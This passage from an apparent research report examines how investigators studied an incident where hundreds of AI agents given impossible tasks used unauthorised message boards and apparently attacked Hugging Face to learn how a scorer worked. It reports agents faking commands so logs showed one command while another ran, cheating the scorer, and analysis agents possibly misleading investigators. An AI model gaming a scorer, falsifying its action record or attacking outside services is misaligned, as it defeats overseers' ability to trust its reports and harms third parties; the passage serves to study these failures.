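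This account depends on connecting the actions of hundreds of agents over several days, so no heat map or list of influential words would have produced it. The investigators traced messages back to the agents that had written them and sorted the messages by type. Sequeira and colleagues grouped StarCraft episodes in a similar way, but here the agents had described their plans in words.

Those words may be incomplete. A model can leave out an influence on its decision, as the untrained models of Cheah and colleagues often did, and a longer chain of thought is not necessarily more complete. The record of actions was also unreliable in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, where the agents had faked commands so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. The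 methods in the earlier sections assume that the log of states and actions is correct.

The investigators also had too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and they made errors that nobody noticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

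The transcripts came from agents that had contacted the message board, so they do not show how often an agent with an impossible task tries to cheat. METR also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI had found agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

A developer could test METR's explanation directly by adding a sentence to the agents' context saying that the scorer checks only the flag, then rerunning them. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, they should now submit the computed flag and stop. METR could not try this on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
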